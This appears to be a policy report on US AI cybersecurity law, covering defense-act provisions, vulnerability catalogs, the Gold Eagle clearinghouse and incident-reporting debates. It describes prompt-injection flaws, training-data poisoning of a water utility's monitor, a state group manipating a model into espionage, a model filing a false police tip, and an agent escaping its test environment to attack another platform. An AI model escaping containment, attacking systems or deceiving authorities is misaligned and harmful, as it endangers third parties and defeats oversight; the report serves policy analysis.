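Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats such as prompt injection, model tampering and data leaks. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by August 31. Three weeks before that deadline, it had not yet submitted the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

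*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The protected material includes model weights, source code and training data. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of military and intelligence networks. Congress told the department to weigh the benefits of these security requirements against the effect of slowing AI development, and set no date for the rules to take effect.

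Section 1532 bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and other covered sources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1533 requires a new team to produce a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

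A weakness of Section 1513 is that its framework could end up relying on contractors to assess their own security. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, through which defense contractors show that they meet security standards. In July 2026 the Pentagon halted that program's second phase, which would have required certificates from outside assessors, and kept self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Officials were still reviewing industry comments in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

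### A water utility buys a monitoring system

Suppose a town's water utility buys an AI system that monitors its chlorine and pump sensors and alerts staff to unusual readings. The vendor retrains the model every month on recent data. An intruder who alters the recorded chlorine levels slightly each week could train the model to classify a dangerous level as normal.

With good practices in place, the town would have several chances to catch this. The vendor could check the new data for tampering before retraining, then test the retrained model on readings that should set off an alarm. The utility could watch for an unexplained drop in alerts. A contract would state who does each job. The utility would also keep a way to run the plant without the model.

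| Regime | What the utility must do | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Nothing. The guidelines advised it to list its AI uses and divide duties with the vendor | Nothing. NIST's companion was voluntary |
| Action Plan | Nothing. It "should" use a secure-by-design system if this use is safety-critical | Nothing, unless the buyer insists |
| 2026 defense act | Nothing | Follow the security rules, once they exist, for AI it supplies to the Pentagon |

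The NIST companion may not fit the product, because it covers generative AI and dual-use foundation models, while a system that flags odd sensor readings is usually a much smaller predictive model. Predictive AI was the most common kind in the sector assessments, according to Industrial Cyber. The vendor could still use many of the companion's practices.

The utility's firmest legal duty comes from a 2018 federal statute that requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including the security of their computer systems. The assessment would cover the AI monitor, but the statute does not require the utility to test the monitor for poisoned data.

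### Can voluntary standards move the market?

CyberScoop reported that critics of CISA's earlier secure-by-design campaign saw its voluntary commitments as a "pinky promise" from technology companies in place of regulation. Companies that break them may lose some goodwill but face no fine.

Supporters answer that standards become binding when buyers write them into contracts. Booth and colleagues designed the NIST companion partly so that buyers could specify in contracts which party is responsible for each practice and how that party will prove it did the work. The law firm Freshfields expects companies that act early on the new defense rules to benefit, since those that invested in meeting earlier Pentagon security requirements gained a competitive edge.

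This argument is strongest for protecting weights. A developer that sells the same model to the Pentagon and to hospitals has good reason to protect every copy, because a thief needs only one. It is weaker for work that depends on the customer, such as watching for tampered sensor data. A small town also has far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

Procurement rules are also slow and easy to reverse. The Pentagon's certification program began with a 2019 statute and took years to come into effect, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, and many contractors were still unprepared. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only from makers that attested to following NIST's secure development practices. It withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left the decision to each agency.

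A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would have the Pentagon create reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with more voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

Another proposal would have the government protect the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for adding AI to the 16 existing critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers and chips. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the group mainly argues that so many other sectors now rely on a few models that one attack could spread across them.

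Designation would give companies priority for federal help, which is often free and includes threat intelligence, security software and support after an attack. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to get this status eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted a dispute over who would lead, and noted that the space and cloud industries have made similar requests.

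Designation is better justified as a way to organize help than as a way to make developers improve their security, because it does not itself impose security rules on companies. Water is already a critical infrastructure sector, yet the utility in the example above had no federal duty to check its AI for poisoned data.

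## Recording AI vulnerabilities and incidents, and sharing them

A bank or water utility cannot protect itself against a flaw in its AI system that it does not know about. Security teams have had a common system for listing flaws in ordinary software since 1999. In 2024, members of both parties in Congress proposed extending this system to AI and adding a public record of AI incidents. Their bills failed, and the Trump administration has since relied mainly on companies to share information voluntarily.

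### How ordinary software flaws get their numbers

When someone finds a security flaw in software, an organization authorized by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, often the software's maker, gives the flaw a number. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that many programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text. CISA sponsors the CVE program, and the nonprofit MITRE runs it.

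A Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number lets a hospital, its software vendor and CISA know they are talking about the same flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds details such as the affected versions and a severity score from 0 to 10 (the Log4j flaw scored 10). A security team can search its computers for the affected versions and install the fix.

In *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a short summary of their bill, Senators Warner and Tillis argued that AI needs more than existing vulnerability catalogs. Citing NIST, they wrote that AI systems are more opaque than ordinary software and that their failures are harder to reproduce and predict. This makes a catalog entry hard to fill in. A prompt injection might work only half the time, like the attack on ChatGPT Agent. A company can change a model on its servers without giving it a new version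 number. Retraining might make an attack less likely to succeed without stopping it, so there may be no "fixed" version to install.

But some AI flaws fit the catalogs well. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The flaw was specific to one product, and Microsoft could fix it. It is much harder to catalog the general tendency of language models to follow instructions they find in a document.

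### The two bills of 2024

Warner, a Democrat, and Tillis, a Republican, introduced the Secure AI Act on May 1, 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA as U.S. Congress' *Secure A.I. Act* (2024), set these deadlines, counted from the day it became law:

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | NIST | Start evaluating whether existing standards for reporting flaws work for AI |
| 90 days | CISA | Bring experts together to develop supply-chain practices for AI |
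| 90 days | NSA | Establish an AI Security Center |
| 180 days | NIST and CISA | Start updating the NVD and the CVE program to include AI vulnerabilities |
| 1 year | NIST, with CISA | Set up a voluntary public database of AI incidents |

The bill gave the agencies 180 days to begin updating the two catalogs but set no deadline for finishing. It also required them to develop another process for any AI flaws that did not suit the catalogs.

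Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could report confirmed or suspected incidents to the new database. NIST would decide which were serious enough to include, giving priority to incidents that involved critical infrastructure, could do severe harm or affected widely used systems. It would link reports of the same incident under one identifier and keep victims anonymous unless they agreed to be named. The database would also cover "near miss" events, according to *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024).

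The supply-chain work would look at the risks of relying on remote and foreign workers to label data or give feedback on a model's answers, and of training on large public datasets. The NSA center would offer outside researchers a subsidized place to test companies' private models, if the companies agreed. The NSA had already opened a center with the same name in September 2023, so the bill would mainly have written it into law and given it some new duties.

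IBM supported the bill but urged Congress to fund the tracking systems adequately. Funding was already a concern because NIST had cut back its analysis of new entries in the National Vulnerability Database in February 2024, and a large backlog had built up.

Representative Deborah Ross and colleagues from both parties introduced the House bill, H.R. 9720, in September 2024. It addressed the funding problem by requiring NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD only if Congress provided the money. It also took a more cautious approach to incidents, with NIST first consulting on how voluntary tracking might work. The funding condition was realistic given NIST's workload, but it meant that the bill could pass without changing anything.

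The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also covers incident reporting, but as a requirement for large developers instead of a voluntary database.

### Three cases under the Senate bill's definitions

The Secure AI Act defines vulnerabilities, security incidents and safety incidents separately. An AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit to subvert its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A security incident is an event that makes it easier for a third party to extract information about an AI system or manipulate it to subvert any of these properties. A safety incident is an event that increases the risk that operating an AI system will "result in physical or psychological harm" or endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment".

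If an attacker slips false readings into the training data for a water utility's AI monitor, that is a security incident, because it lets a third party corrupt the system. The weakness that let the false data in is an AI vulnerability, and the bill names data poisoning as an example of how someone might exploit one. The attack is also a safety incident if the monitor could then miss a dangerous chlorine level. An employee who entered the wrong readings by accident would put the town in the same danger, but this would not be a security incident because no third party was involved.

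In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". This was arguably a safety incident, because a false murder tip could send officers after an innocent person. It was not a security incident, because no outsider had manipulated the model. But the tip was marked as spam, and NIST might have decided that the risk was too small to record.

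Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to find an ordinary flaw in a bank's software, break in and steal money. The flaw can get a CVE number, but it is not an AI vulnerability because it isn't in an AI system. If the model did what the criminal asked, the break-in is not an AI security incident either. It might count as an AI safety incident, since stealing money endangers property, although that seems an odd term for theft.

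| Case | AI vulnerability | Security incident | Safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training set | Yes, the weakness that let the data in | Yes | If it endangers people or property |
| False police tip | No | No | Arguably |
| Bank hacked with AI | No | Probably not | Possibly, on a literal reading |

The bank case is harder to classify if the criminal has to trick the model into helping. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its model into carrying out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign. The bill covers manipulating an AI system to attack that system or an "adjacent system", but it does not define "adjacent". The systems of a victim with no connection to Anthropic probably would not count as adjacent.

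The bill therefore works best for attacks *on* AI. Its sponsors wrote it in 2024, before models hacked well enough to make the bank case a pressing concern. A similar database today would need a category for attacks that use AI.

### The AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects warnings about attacks from companies in one sector, such as water or finance, and shares them with the rest of the sector. Sharing within a sector may not be enough. In May 2000, a financial-sector group learned of the ILOVEYOU computer worm hours before the government did but didn't directly alert the relevant agencies, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security. The worm eventually reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices.

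The Action Plan, in the text reproduced by AGORA, recommended that Homeland Security work with CAISI and the national cyber director to lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The center would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The plan also recommended that the department advise companies on fixing AI vulnerabilities, and that agencies tell companies about the vulnerabilities they know of, using existing channels where possible.

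Executive Order 14306, which Trump signed in June 2025, gave the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence until November 1, 2025, to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing processes for tracking and reporting software flaws. The task came from an order Biden had signed four days before leaving office, and Trump kept it with a new deadline. The Action Plan recommended that the same agencies encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information as they carried out Trump's order. Unlike the Secure AI Act, the order did not call for a public database.

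The AI-ISAC has moved slowly. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported in February 2026 that Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he had no completion date. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that he wanted to avoid a government center running parallel to industry's own efforts. Duplication is a real risk because leading developers had already agreed in 2025 to share threat information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But an industry group can leave out the hospitals and utilities that use its members' models.

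It is unclear whether the AI-ISAC has moved past the draft stage. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (September 2026), the law firm Wiley Rein's guide to companies' options, covers federal, state and private programs but does not mention the AI-ISAC.

### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

By then the administration was running a different sharing program. Section 2(d) of the 2026 order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the White House launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already taking in and checking vulnerabilities at launch.

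Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search its software and finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of companies use. Under Gold Eagle:

1. The bank can submit the flaw, but does not have to.
2. Staff check that it is real and that nobody has already reported it.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide how urgent it is and work on a fix.
4. The clearinghouse passes the details to the software's maker and others who need them, through a platform that CISA already uses for disclosing flaws.

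Gold Eagle handles software flaws in general, while the AI-ISAC would handle threats to AI systems. The clearinghouse could have helped the bank in the third test case if someone had found the flaw before the criminal did. It was not designed for poisoned training data. Wiley Rein's guide notes that companies should still report break-ins through the usual channels.

AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates fixes and does not order companies to make them, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026). A central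 store of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a hacker, and at launch officials were still building a way to distribute the details without leaks.

### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports a flaw might worry that its regulator or a customer will use the report against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called "CISA 2015", but separate from the agency CISA) reduces this risk. Agencies cannot release information shared under the act in response to public-records requests, or use it against the company in regulatory proceedings. The act also gives companies antitrust protection and shields them from lawsuits over sharing through designated Homeland Security channels.

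Even so, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). Wiley Rein's guide suggests that contracts with participants could fill gaps in the statute.

It is also unclear how much AI information the act covers. CNAS points out that Homeland Security's November 2025 update to its guidance on the act does not mention AI. A developer that spots a rival distilling its model might want to warn other developers about the pattern of questions the rival is asking. But those questions can look like ordinary use by a paying customer, so the developer's lawyers may be unsure whether the act protects the warning. CNAS wants Congress to make this coverage explicit.

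Congress has instead extended the act for months at a time. It lapsed for more than six weeks starting in September 2025 and again briefly in early 2026, before lawmakers extended it through September. By November, it was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune. Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal and wants to remove the liability protections.

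A White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. A congressional staffer estimated that sharing would fall by 80 to 90 percent if the act expired, though this is one person's guess, and some sharing would continue under existing contracts. Still, companies have good reason to hesitate before joining a new program when their legal protection could end within weeks.

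### The unfinished rule on reporting attacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered companies to tell CISA about a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties start only once CISA completes a rule specifying who must report and what they must report.

CISA proposed the rule in 2024. In February 2026, nearly four years after the act became law, Andersen still hoped to make an announcement about it within weeks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The rule would apply to a hacked power company whether or not the attacker used AI. It would do little about incidents that involve no break-in, such as the Philadelphia tip.

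Since 2022, federal banking regulators have separately required banks, including the one in the third case, to notify them of serious computer incidents within 36 hours.

### CISA's reduced role

CISA, which would have to receive those reports and act on them, lost about a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*. It had not replaced its chief AI officer and was not among the first agencies to get access to Mythos. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with.

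Trump's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs at CISA, while the agency's acting director told staff that it planned to hire more than 300 people. Some experts doubted how effective CISA was even before the cuts. Still, it helps manage Gold Eagle and would probably play a large part in the AI-ISAC, so both depend on CISA having enough staff.

CISA was also missing when Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026 (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Trump assigned the group to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure, and dealing with critical infrastructure is much of what CISA does. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

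### What the task force wants reported

The task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on February 12, 2027. The week it adopted the charter, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a senior defense official and vice chair of the task force, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

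On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences", according to the Reuters report. Michael also described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Together, the two efforts could cover both the bank and the false police tip.

### Should reporting be mandatory?

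Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that people are more candid when they do not expect punishment. If reporting a near miss could lead to a fine, a company might quietly fix the problem, and others would learn nothing from it. Rules written too early could also entrench bad definitions, and the three test cases show how uncertain the definitions still are. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry, according to Starks (2026), in *National cyber director*.

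The case for mandatory reporting is that companies have the least reason to disclose their most embarrassing incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed more such breakouts, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, according to The Express Tribune. This is strong evidence against relying on goodwill alone, because these large companies have safety staff and had every reason to know that officials were interested.

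Warner and Tillis cite aviation as an industry where incident reporting improved safety. Aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines and other aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

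A similar split would make sense for AI. Developers would have to meet a fixed deadline for reporting a short list of serious events, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model breaking into someone else's computers. Reporting near misses and newly found vulnerabilities could stay voluntary, with lasting legal protection for those who report them. The government would need a new statute to impose such a duty on AI developers generally. According to Stan, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its October meeting.
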